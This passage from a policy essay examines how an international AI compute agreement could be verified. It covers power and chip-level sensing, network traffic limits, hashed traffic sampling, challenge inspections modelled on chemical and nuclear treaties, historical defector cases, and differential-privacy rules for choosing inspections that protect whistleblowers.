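A focused investigation burdens both sides. The IAEA, for example, responds to some ambiguous findings by recounting a facility's entire stock of nuclear material. Baker and colleagues see a benefit in this burden, because it gives companies a reason to keep their records in order. They would also allow partial penalties, so that a party can't escape punishment for a large violation by splitting it into many ambiguous ones.

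To avoid warning the company, the verifier starts with the power and network records that it already receives from every site.

### What power records can show

An agreement could put a sealed meter on the power supply of each declared site. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, whereas measuring individual chips may mean altering the servers. Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and generators that bypass the meter. The owner could insist that inspectors read the meters on site under supervision, and could open a random sample of the meters to check for unauthorised functions.

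Power is a poor measure of how much computing took place, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the A100, an older Nvidia chip, used from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format and the values it was multiplying. A company can therefore cheat by doing its declared work with less energy and using the energy saved for hidden work. Even with the number format of the declared work fixed, the researchers hid operations equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. If the same share held for all of data centre 14, the company could hide 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than the entire invented run.

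The verifier can narrow the gap by re-running the declared work to see how much energy it should need. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that this lowers the maximum a company could hide from 116% of capacity to 34%. (The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format.) But the 34% figure holds only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the company's chips, and no method of measuring it is ready. Even under the paper's most favourable assumptions, the company could hide 5.9% of capacity. At data centre 14, that is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, nine times the ban threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. These totals are only a rough guide, since the measurements come from single chips and nobody has extended the calculation to a whole site.

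The rhythm of the power use is better evidence. In ordinary training, the chips compute and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which causes the rise and fall in power that the engineer noticed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a program that tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases, and needed only two meter readings a second.

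Hiding the rhythm was possible but took much more computing. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows, but the program still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small-scale training, such disguises needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. At data centre 14, even 93% more would lengthen the run from 90 days to 174, giving witnesses and inspectors more time.

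These detection rates all come from simulated power data. The program detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off. It searched for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss the dip every 40 seconds that the engineer's colleague described. The intermediary removed that detail to protect a secret method, which weakened the test. The verifier could search every site for slower rhythms without a hint from her, but would probably get more false alarms.

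### Sensors on single chips

Measurements on individual chips are more precise. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power draw of one H200, a successor to the H100, to tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The sensor has to follow the chip over time because a fixed measure can mistake other work for training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), 101 of 286 non-training set-ups looked like training when judged by the number of operations a chip performs per byte of data it moves.

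In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a method that needs no examples of training. The verifier records the current a chip draws during its declared work and later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It found all 188 bursts of training hidden among customer work, with a median delay of three seconds.

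It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, sensors on all 20,000 chips at data centre 14 would raise about 55,000 false alarms a day, so the verifier would have to look for large groups of chips that raise the alarm together.

The recording is a weak point because the company runs the chip while the verifier records. When Kimpson mixed 18 windows of training into the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the method missed one disguised run completely and gave no sign of a problem. The company could do the same if it knew when the verifier was recording.

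### Why traffic between chips is better evidence

Training and serving customers differ more clearly in what the chips send one another. During ordinary training, chips across the site must combine their corrections to the model's weights after every step. For a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each, those corrections total about a terabyte. To serve customers, a small group of chips can hold a copy of the model and answer by itself, so only text has to leave the group.

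Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the traffic instead of interpreting it. Chips in groups of 128 could exchange data freely with each other but would have only a narrow connection to everything else. Suppose data centre 14 produces two million tokens a second for its customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sending tokens one at a time adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each. Each of the 156 groups would then have to send about 2.6 megabytes a second. Sending a terabyte over a connection of that size takes four and a half days, so the groups could combine their results only 20 times in 90 days.

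Enforcing such a limit doesn't require reading code or messages. A single group could still train a model alone, but under the earlier assumptions the group would perform only 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, less than half the draft's ban threshold.

New training methods are a bigger threat to this idea. Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training, which lets poorly connected chips work together, as one of the core difficulties of verification. The secret method at data centre 14 would be a step towards such training because its chips exchange results less often.

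A verifier could also tap the cables between the chips to learn what they are doing. The data would need to show that a cluster ran only the work its owner claims, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Cankaya and colleagues leave these cables to later work and monitor the ones that connect a data centre to the outside. Traffic on those cables is informative too, because serving two million tokens a second would send out about 400 megabytes a second, while a training run needs to send out very little. But the company could fill the cables with meaningless encrypted data, so the verifier also has to test what the traffic contained.

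### Re-running a sample

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that hashes the data entering and leaving a data centre and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The company keeps the data itself. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the company can check that only hashes are sent. Nobody has built the device yet, but its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

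If data centre 14 had one, the verifier could test the declaration like this:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random from the past 40 days.
2. The company loads the matching requests and answers into a trusted cluster, along with the model that it says produced them.
3. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, runs the requests again and compares the answers.
4. It measures how much chip time the sampled work needs, and from this estimates the total for all customers. It compares the estimate with the 19.2 million chip-hours that the site had available.
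5. It outputs one word for the whole test, "pass" or "fail".

Giving one verdict on the whole sample, instead of one on each record, reduces the disclosure from potentially thousands of bits to one. The sample can be fairly small. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Suppose real customers needed only a tenth of the site's chip time. The company would then have to explain the other 17.3 million chip-hours. If it makes up answers that no model produced, they won't match when the cluster runs the requests again. If it has a model answer made-up requests, it uses the computing it wanted for training. It might escape detection by reporting work that seems to need far more computing than it used, such as one request repeated a million times and answered from storage. Baker and colleagues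 say that detecting code and data designed to fool such tests is an open problem.

Honest companies can fail too, because a model may give different answers to the same request. This can happen when chips add numbers in a different order and round them differently, or when other customers' requests were in the same batch. Baker and colleagues identify six such causes and a relatively simple remedy for each, such as using whole-number arithmetic. But the company has to adopt the remedies before it serves its customers. Otherwise the cluster must accept small differences, and a violator can use that leeway to hide false records. After a "fail", the company's own staff should be able to look inside the cluster for an innocent error before any inspector sees a file.

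The trusted cluster is itself missing. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the wider field as "unevenly mature in practice", which fits the state of these methods:

| Method | Evidence so far | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter for a whole site | Simulated data | Performance at a real data centre; slow rhythms |
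| Current sensor on each chip | Tests on single chips | Use on thousands of chips; honest reference recordings |
| Traffic limits between groups of chips | A proposal that needs only minor changes to existing technology | Resistance to training methods that exchange little data |
| Taps between chips | A research problem | Whether the data can show that only the declared work ran |
| Hashes of a site's outside traffic | A design | A working device |
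| Re-running samples | Remedies for mismatched answers on paper | A cluster that rivals trust; tricks with cheap work |

If an agreement came into force next year, its verifier would have power meters, data on network traffic volume, and people, but probably no pass/fail test that both sides trusted.

### How much a result should count

Since every test makes mistakes, the verifier has to weigh the result together with the tip. Suppose 1% of sites violate the agreement. A violation produces a tip in 30% of cases, and a compliant site attracts a false one in 0.5%. The chance that a site with a tip is in violation is then

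(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 38%.

With these invented rates, a tip is 60 times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one. That is three times the weight that the engineer's bare form had earlier, which might be reasonable for a channel that also confirms where the reporter works.

Now add a technical test that detects 80% of violations and raises a false alarm at 5% of compliant sites. The table shows the results for 20,000 imaginary sites:

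| Group | Violating | Compliant | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 200 | 19,800 | 1% |
| Sites with a tip | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| Tip and a positive test | 48 | 5 | 91% |
| Tip and a negative test | 12 | 94 | 11% |

Much of the confidence in a positive result comes from the tip that prompted the test. If the verifier ran the same test on every site, 160 violating and 990 compliant sites would test positive, so a positive result would mean only a 14% chance of a violation.

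A negative result doesn't clear the company, because the chance of a violation is still 11%, eleven times the starting figure. If the company knows how to disguise its training, and this halves the detection rate to 40%, the chance of a violation after a negative test rises to 28%.

Repeating the same test adds little, since whatever caused an error the first time will probably cause it again, so a different kind of test helps more. If the power test is positive, the chance of a violation is 91%, which justifies sending inspectors. If an independent test with the same error rates is also positive, the chance rises to over 99%, which would justify an accusation.

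### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains one of the strongest rights of inspection that states have accepted. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and it gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of the request, but only if three-quarters of its 41 members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

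The inspectors may still have to wait outside the site, because the accused state can negotiate over its boundary and has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it in. Including the minimum notice, that makes five days, in which continued training at data centre 14 would add 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors can monitor the exits in the meantime and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or their private cars. Those limits are tolerable when the evidence is drums of chemicals, but someone could carry a model's weights out in a pocket.

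Inside the site, inspectors work under managed access. If the state closes off part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way. The left column lists measures the Convention allows, and the right column shows how inspectors could adapt them to a data centre.

| Chemical plant | Data centre |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers and cover sensitive equipment | Cover custom circuit boards and cabling, but leave the chips countable |
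| Log off computers | Lock the screens, while a program that both sides have approved reads the logs |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals and their breakdown products | Test logs only for training above the agreed limit |
| Let inspectors choose a number or percentage of buildings to enter | Let inspectors choose the racks to examine |
| Admit only individual inspectors to the most sensitive rooms | Do the same in control rooms |

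Logging off the computers is the measure that would most weaken inspections if an AI agreement copied it unchanged, because nearly all the evidence is on those computers.

The OPCW's analysis software is the closest existing model for a pass/fail test. Inspectors run a sample through an instrument that separates its chemicals and measures a pattern for each. In a restricted mode, the software compares these patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the Convention and reports only the matches, so the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes.

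A test of this kind can miss a violation that nobody thought to list. The Novichok agents that Vil Mirzayanov helped to expose were not on the Convention's lists until 2019, so a search limited to those lists would probably have missed them. A program that looks for known training methods could also miss a new one, which is a reason to test for the amount of computing instead.

As of June 2026, according to Scher, no state had used its right to request a challenge inspection. A state that requests one and finds nothing embarrasses itself and may provoke a request in return, so governments have preferred to raise their doubts privately. The OPCW has practised with mock inspections, but these can't show how well managed access would work in a real inspection of a state with something to hide.

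### The nuclear agency's special inspections

The IAEA has a comparable power. Under its standard safeguards agreements, it can ask for a special inspection if the information a state provides, including the results of routine inspections, is not enough for the agency to do its job. It carried one out in Romania in 1992 at the new government's request.

North Korea was a harder case. The IAEA's laboratory analysis did not match the country's plutonium declaration, and American satellite images suggested that two undeclared sites held nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board then reported the country to the UN Security Council. The inspectors never determined what was at the sites, but the refusal was a clear breach that governments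 could respond to.

Many states have since accepted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit additional locations on 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a site for a routine visit, they can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice. An AI agreement could go further. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at monitored sites. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector who works at data centre 14 every day could check the halls the engineer named without having to give notice. Challenge inspections would then matter mainly for hidden sites.

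### Three insiders and what inspectors found

In 1991, after the Gulf War, an Iraqi engineer defected and told American officials about a secret programme to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq for years without finding it. In June, inspectors acting on intelligence went to a military camp near Abu Ghraib, where guards kept them out for days. When the inspectors reached a second site, near Fallujah, trucks were leaving with the equipment. Soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors took photographs, and Iraq admitted to the programme in early July.

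The inspections confirmed that the programme existed but not everything the defector reportedly said about it. Press reports at the time said he had claimed that Iraq had made about 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but inspectors found evidence of far less. An insider can be right about a violation and badly wrong about its size, so those enforcing an agreement should not discard the engineer's tip just because she has miscounted the chips.

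Vladimir Pasechnik ran an institute in Leningrad that belonged to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western agencies had believed. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so the United States and Britain pressed Moscow in private. In January 1991, a joint team visited four sites, including his institute.

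The Soviet hosts had more than a year to prepare. Ken Alibek, then deputy head of the organisation behind the programme, later described how staff removed or hid incriminating equipment before the visit. The team still saw a chamber for testing explosions, heard a scientist mention work on smallpox, and concluded that the programme was offensive. The hosts denied it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Alibek defected that year and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. The inspection supported Pasechnik's account, but Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's confirmation did more to settle the question.

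"Curveball" was the codename of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. Starting in 2000, he told German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in trucks. The Germans gave American intelligence reports of the interviews but did not let its officers question him. US Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

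Three days later, UN inspectors went to the site where al-Janabi said the trucks were loaded. A wall blocked the route the trucks would have had to take, and samples showed no trace of biological agents. The United States and its allies invaded in March anyway. Investigators found no such trucks after the war, and al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

The inspectors had refuted a central detail in time, but governments had already committed to the story. The case also shows why an intermediary office that hides its source must still let someone else test the claim. The engineer's form lists what to check for this reason.

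### False tips and fishing for secrets

Al-Janabi lied because he wanted to bring down the Iraqi government. A rival company or state might lie to place its own inspectors inside data centre 14, force a costly shutdown, or get a hint about how a competitor trains its models.

False tips also make true ones less useful. Suppose rivals submit so many that 5% of compliant sites attract a false tip, instead of 0.5%. With the other earlier figures unchanged, the chance that a tipped site is in violation is then 6%. A positive test raises it to only 49%, compared with 91% before.

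Inspecting in steps gives partial protection against tips meant to expose a rival's secrets. If the records checked at the first step look normal, the accuser gains nothing and the company never hears of the tip. If a case goes further, inspectors should use the same agreed tests whatever the site, so that nobody can use a tip to add a test that probes a rival's code. Inspectors should come from neutral states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser may send an observer, but only if the accused agrees.

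Rules on who approves an inspection matter as much. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council objects. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, would require 30 of 51 council members to vote in favour. This protects better against abuse but makes it easier for a violator's allies to block an inspection. Neither rule would suit the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, because its council would begin with only the United States and China. If both had to agree, the accused could always refuse. To avoid this problem for search warrants, Scher suggests approval by an international judge whom the host country has accepted in advance.

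Governments should also have a reason not to make accusations lightly. The council of the Chemical Weapons Convention can consider making a government pay part of the cost of an inspection if its accusation was abusive. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, so a wasted visit left one fewer that might have found something. An AI agreement could set a similar quota for requests from governments. It should not limit tips from insiders, because a violator would be safe once the quota ran out. The agreement should also provide for compensation to a company if a shutdown turns out to be groundless.

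These safeguards would not stop a patient rival from stealing a method by learning a single bit of information from each legitimate-looking request. But this would be slow and expensive, and the company could see the pattern in the requests.

### Evidence that disappears before inspectors arrive

In 1991 Iraq had to move its magnets on trucks, which people could photograph. Nuclear material also leaves traces. Syria levelled the site of a suspected reactor after Israel bombed it in 2007, but IAEA inspectors found uranium particles there the next year.

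Computing leaves much less evidence behind. The company could copy a two-terabyte model elsewhere in under three minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at the edge of a data centre. Deleting the logs might be just as quick. Even two hours' notice of an inspection is too long if the only evidence is on the company's own drives.

The best protection is to collect evidence before anyone is under suspicion, because the company can't change meter readings, network volumes or daily hashes that the verifier already holds. The power utility and the network operator may have their own records too. None of this evidence would reveal the model's design, but together it could show that the site was busy for 40 days without enough customers to explain it.

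Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the underlying data, meaning what customers send and receive, would add around 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Because the data can be very private, they also suggest deleting it after perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong. That would be too soon for the engineer's tip, which arrived on day 40. Under another of their ideas, which fits this case better, the verifier picks a small random sample from the hashes and the company keeps only those records for longer.

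When inspectors arrive, they should secure the drives before discussing anything. Both sides could disconnect the site's storage from outside networks, hash its contents and put their own seals on it. The drives would stay in the building, so the company would keep its secrets, but nobody could alter the files unnoticed. Tests in the trusted cluster could follow days later.

Missing logs are evidence of a violation. Suppose half of all violators destroy their logs when they hear of an inspection, while 2% of compliant companies lose theirs by accident. Missing logs would then raise the chance of a violation after a tip from 38% to 94%, a larger increase than a positive test gives. This depends on accidental losses being rare, so the agreement has to require companies to keep copies and report any loss at once. Otherwise, a violator could claim that a disk had failed, and the verifier would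 have no good reason to doubt it.

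## How a report or an inspection can identify the reporter

Inspectors who reach data centre 14 within days of the engineer's report may save the logs, but the company can infer from their arrival that somebody has probably talked. Even if she reports through an anonymous channel, the company can use the contents of her message or the verifier's next actions to identify her.

### Details that only a few people knew

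The company may see the report, for example if it leaks or if the accused government has a right to read it. Even if the company never sees the report, the inspectors' questions can reveal its contents. In the form, the engineer suggests checking power and network records since 1 March. If the inspectors ask for exactly those records, the company learns that its informant knew when the training began.

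The power readings for all four halls narrow the suspects to the six people who could see them, and each further detail shortens the list. The engineer has also read the March declaration. If 40 of the 200 people at the site have read it, then on average only one of the other five has, so a report that reveals both details leaves about two suspects, including the engineer.

Her evidence can also identify her. The proof from the dashboard covers 1 March to 10 April, so the company could look up who opened the dashboard on 10 April. Her hash of the previous day's log suggests that she is one of the people who could copy that log.

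The verifier can blur much of this. Inspectors could ask for all records since January, and a program could hash every log on the site instead of searching for a particular one. The intermediary could change "10 April" to "early April" before forwarding the form. But blurring makes the tip harder to check, and it can't hide the reporter among more people if only a few knew the information.

Companies that compartmentalise strictly keep such groups small on purpose, which also lets them set traps. A company could tell each of the six people a slightly different number of chips, such as 19,600 or 20,300, and see which figure appears in a report. The engineer's "about 20,000 chips" would defeat this trap, which is another reason to report orders of magnitude. An agreement could also counter compartmentalisation by letting everyone at a site read the site's declaration, so that knowing its contents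 would not identify anyone.

### An inspection soon after a report

Timing can expose her even if nobody at the company ever sees the report. Suppose there are 1,000 declared sites and the verifier inspects one at random each day, so any given site has about a 0.7% chance of a visit in a week. Suppose also that the verifier always inspects within a week of a tip, and that the company puts the chance of a tip in any week at 1%. When inspectors arrive, the company can calculate the chance that a tip brought them:

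0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.007) ≈ 59%.

If all 200 people at the site are equally likely to have sent the report, each has about a 0.3% chance of being the reporter. If only six knew about the training, each has about a 10% chance, and a ruthless employer might punish all six. Automation also reduces the number of suspects, because a site with 20 employees has only 20.

A company can also narrow its search by combining the two kinds of clue. Suppose the 200 employees take turns visiting the verifier's secured building over 20 working days, ten each day. A company that expects the verifier to act within three working days of a report would start with the 30 most recent visitors. On average, fewer than one of the engineer's five fellow suspects would be among those 30.

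More than half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, so people who can estimate this risk may stay silent. A verifier therefore needs to choose inspections by a rule it can explain to potential reporters in advance.

### A definition of deniability

The computer scientists Richter and Kusner propose such a rule. It builds on differential privacy, a standard way to limit what published results reveal about any one entry in a database. In their version, the entries are reports and the published result is the full sequence of sites the verifier chooses to inspect.

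Let *R* be the record of how many reports arrive about each site in each round, and let *R′* be the same record with one report added or removed. *M* is the verifier's rule for choosing sites, which includes some randomness. The rule meets the definition if, for every such pair and every set *A* of possible inspection sequences,

Pr[*M*(*R*) ∈ *A*] ≤ Pr[*M*(*R′*) ∈ *A*] + δ.

*A* could be "inspectors visit data centre 14 in the first week" or any other pattern that the company might look for. With a δ of 0.1, one report can change the probability of that pattern by at most ten percentage points. (The usual definition of differential privacy also allows the probability to grow by a constant factor, but Richter and Kusner leave that out.)

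The analysis treats the inspected organisation itself as the adversary. It assumes the organisation knows the rule and all its settings, sees every choice of site, and knows about every other report, but doesn't know whether this particular report exists. An employer that knows less can do no better at working out whether it does.

Suppose the company believed beforehand that the engineer had reported it with probability π, where π is at most one half. Without watching the inspections, its best guess is that she didn't, which is right with probability 1 − π. Any method of guessing from the inspections has a detection rate *D* and a false alarm rate *F*, and the definition means that *D* − *F* can't exceed δ. The method improves on the simple guess by

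π*D* − (1 − π)*F* ≤ π(*D* − *F*) ≤ πδ.

The same argument works when π is above one half, so the company's chance of guessing correctly never rises by more than δ/2. If δ is 0.1 and the company starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, that chance can rise to at most 55%. If the company starts 90% sure that she is innocent, it can be right at most 91% of the time.

That is an average over all possible outcomes, so a particular outcome can be much worse. With 1,000 sites, the definition would allow one report to raise a site's chance of being chosen from 0.1% to 10.1%. Usually the inspectors still wouldn't come, and the company would learn almost nothing. But if they came, a company that had put the chance of a report at 1% would now put it at about 50%. The engineer should therefore ask what her employer would infer from a visit, as well as what δ is.

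### Why random choices alone don't work

The simplest rule is to always inspect the site with the most reports, but this gives the reporter almost no deniability. With ten sites and no other reports, a single tip raises a site's chance of inspection from 10% to 100%. Always choosing the site at random gives perfect deniability but ignores the tips.

Randomised response is a compromise that the statistician Stanley Warner invented for surveys in 1965. In a survey about tax evasion, for example, each person secretly draws a card. 70% of the cards read "I have evaded tax" and the rest read "I have not". The person says only whether the card is true for them. A "yes" doesn't prove that they evaded tax, but the researcher can still estimate how many people did. If nobody had evaded tax, 30% would answer yes, and each 1% of people who had would add 0.4 percentage points. A result of 34% therefore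 suggests that 10% evaded tax.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) applies this kind of randomness to protecting informants. In its model, an authority wants to act on an employee's messages, but the employer can threaten to retaliate against the employee if the authority intervenes. The more closely interventions depend on the messages, the better the employer can target its threats. An authority that responds too readily therefore stops receiving reports. It does better if it ignores some reports and sometimes intervenes without one.

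A verifier could apply the idea by choosing a site at random with probability *p* and otherwise inspecting the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that *p* has to be very high. Consider the first choice among *C* sites. If nobody has reported anything, each site has a chance of 1/*C*. One report about data centre 14 raises its chance to (1 − *p*) + *p*/*C*. The difference can't exceed δ, so

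(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*C*) ≤ δ, which means *p* ≥ 1 − δ*C*/(*C* − 1).

With ten sites and a δ of 0.1, at least 89% of the choices must be random. A random choice misses the most-reported site 90% of the time, so the verifier picks the wrong site at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% if every choice were random. This minimum would still be 80% if 50 people reported the same site, because the rule depends only on which site has the most reports.

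### Adding noise to the counts

Richter and Kusner's alternative puts the randomness into the counts. In each round, the verifier takes these steps:

1. It adds the new reports about each site to that site's running total since its last inspection.
2. It adds random noise, positive or negative, to every total.
3. It inspects the site with the highest noisy total.
4. It sets that site's total back to zero and restarts its noise.

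One extra report now makes little difference because the noise is several times larger, but a large number of reports about one site still stands out.

The noise needs care, because a report stays in its site's total until the next inspection and can influence every choice until then. If the verifier drew unrelated noise for each round, hiding one report across 50 rounds would take noise with a standard deviation of about 28 reports. The algorithm instead combines each round's fresh random number with shrinking shares of the earlier ones: half of the last, three-eighths of the one before, and so on. The standard deviation of the fresh numbers is

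σ = *M* / (2Φ⁻¹((1 + δ)/2)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and *M* depends on the number of rounds, *T*:

*M*² = *f*₀² + *f*₁² + … + *f*²_(*T*−1), with *f*₀ = 1 and *fₖ* = (1 − 1/(2*k*)) *fₖ*₋₁.

For a δ of 0.1 and 50 rounds, *M* is about 1.52 and Φ⁻¹(0.55) is about 0.126, so σ is about 6 reports. Including the shares of earlier numbers, the noise in a site's total grows to at most about 9 reports. Lengthening the schedule to 1,000 rounds raises σ to only 7.2, but halving δ for stronger deniability roughly doubles the noise.

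The paper's utility theorem limits how often this rule picks the wrong site. If one site has the most reports, the chance of missing it is at most

the sum, over all other sites, of Φ(−*g* / (√2 σ)),

where *g* is the leader's advantage over that other site, counting both real reports and leftover noise from earlier rounds. In the first round there is no leftover noise, so the advantage is simply the difference in reports. The table shows the chance that the verifier picks data centre 14 in the first of 50 rounds, if there are ten sites, δ is 0.1 and nobody has reported the other nine. The last column follows from the noise formula.

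| Reports about data centre 14 | Always inspect the most-reported site | Randomised response, at best | Noisy counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 100% | 20% | 16% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 56% |
| 20 | 100% | 20% | 94% |

Noisy counts are worse than the best possible randomised response for one or two reports but far better for ten or more. They also make the bad case described earlier less severe. With 1,000 sites, one report would raise a site's chance of a visit in the first round from 0.1% to about 0.17%, so a visit would raise the company's suspicion only from 1% to about 1.7%.

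Richter and Kusner ran two simulations. In the first, one site had between 0 and 128 reports, between 4 and 199 other sites had none, and the verifier made a single choice. They repeated each setting 1,000 times. As the number of reports grew, the noisy-count rule's errors fell quickly, while randomised response hardly improved. Adding more sites made the task only slightly harder.

The second simulation ran for 1,000 rounds with 50 sites and a δ of 0.1. One site received an average of one report per round, and each of the others received 0.2. The researchers measured how many fewer reports the inspected site had than the most-reported one. Noisy counts did nearly as well as always inspecting the most-reported site, while randomised response did much worse. The comparison put randomised response at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers made it choose at random 99.99% of the time,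 although another of their proofs shows that 99.8% would be enough. Choosing at random 99.8% of the time is still close to pure chance, so the result would probably have been similar.

These simulations assume far more reports than an AI treaty would receive. The second simulation produces about 11 reports per round, or nearly 11,000 in total. If each of the 200 people at data centre 14 has a 1% chance of reporting the training, the verifier can expect two reports.

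### What a single tip can achieve

No algorithm that satisfies the definition can respond strongly to a single tip, because one report may raise a site's chance of inspection by at most δ. The effects of several reports can at most add up, so with ten sites and a δ of 0.1, raising a site's chance from 10% to 90% takes at least eight reports.

Waiting doesn't avoid the limit either, because the limit applies to the whole inspection schedule, not just the next choice of site. In the invented example, the training run has 50 days left on 10 April. If the verifier inspects one of 1,000 sites at random each day, data centre 14 has about a 5% chance of a visit before the run ends. With a δ of 0.1, the engineer's report could raise that to 15% at most, so the company would have at least an 85% chance of finishing the run without a visit.

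A verifier that wants her report to raise the chance by 80 percentage points must accept a δ of at least 0.8. If her employer initially thought it equally likely that she had or hadn't reported, it could then guess correctly up to 90% of the time. So no agreement can give whistleblowers both strong formal deniability and prompt, visible action on a single tip.

However, the limit applies only to what the company can observe. The verifier can study power records it already holds, compare them with the declaration, or ask an intelligence agency for satellite images, and none of this appears in the sequence of inspections. The verifier can base all of these steps on her tip without weakening her deniability, which becomes a concern when inspectors have to visit a site.

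### Ways to knock on the door

**Frequent routine inspections** are the best solution because they happen whether or not anyone has sent a tip. If every site has a 10% chance of a visit each day, inspectors have a 41% chance of reaching data centre 14 within five days and a 65% chance within ten. The company learns nothing about a report from their arrival, so δ is zero. But 1,000 sites would need 100 visits a day. Permanent inspectors at the largest sites, or automated tests that run everywhere on the same schedule, would achieve the same thing with less travel.

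A verifier that lacks the resources for this could raise the odds of inspecting a site a little when it has a tip about it. Baker and colleagues mention temporarily increasing the rate of random sampling at a suspicious site. Suppose the usual chance of a visit is 5% a day and the verifier doubles it for a week. The chance of at least one visit that week rises from 30% to 52%, which corresponds to a δ of 0.22. That is a tolerable compromise for some tips, but nearly half of such sites would still go uninspected that week.

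**Delay** protects the engineer against some inferences. If the verifier waits until all 200 employees have had their appointments at the secured building, the company can't link the inspection date to hers. But if inspections are rare, the company will still conclude that someone reported it. Delay also gives the company more time to train.

The verifier could also wait until several people had reported the same site, which would give each of them some cover. But multiple reports may be weak evidence. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who may abuse several victims and faces a punishment much larger than the gain from the crime. Each victim then has more reason to report if the others do, and the reports can become almost worthless as evidence. Witnesses to a training run differ from these victims because they all observe the same violation.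 Still, if the verifier ignores single reports, each witness would have a reason to wait for someone else to report, and a rival could send a few false tips to reach the required number.

**Broader scope** means inspecting other sites at the same time to hide which one was reported. Suppose the verifier inspects only after a tip and adds randomly chosen sites. The company knows it has something to hide, so suppose it sees a 5% chance that the latest tip concerns data centre 14. If inspectors then visit that site and nine others out of 1,000, the company's estimate rises to 85%. With 99 others it rises to 35%, and with 499 to about 10%. A few decoys are therefore nearly useless for hiding the tip from a guilty company, though they may confuse an innocent one.

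The scope of an inspection within a site can also help identify the reporter. Richter and Kusner let the verifier choose a whole organisation, a team or a single safety process as its unit. A smaller unit focuses the search but leaves fewer people who could have made the report. At data centre 14, inspectors should examine every hall and every kind of record in the same order as at any other site.

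**An independent reason for the visit** protects the reporter only if it would have brought inspectors anyway. If every site's meters need recalibrating twice a year and data centre 14 is due this month, a visit there doesn't suggest that someone reported it. An invented meter fault might work once, but companies would soon compare notes and notice that such faults come before accusations.

The power records are a more useful source of independent reasons for an inspection. If the verifier runs the same test on all 1,000 sites every day and always inspects those above a fixed threshold, an alarm at data centre 14 justifies a visit without the engineer's report. But if the verifier lowers the threshold for that site because of her report, the visit depends on her again. The same is true if it examines the records only after a tip and later claims that they alone prompted the inspection.

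Some violations will be too dangerous for the verifier to use any of these methods. It should then act at once, even though the engineer may lose her deniability, but it should make that decision with her if it can. The form could ask whether she consents to an immediate inspection or only to one that would have happened anyway. If she consents to an immediate inspection, the verifier could offer her a way out of the country before the inspectors arrive.

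### What the guarantee leaves out

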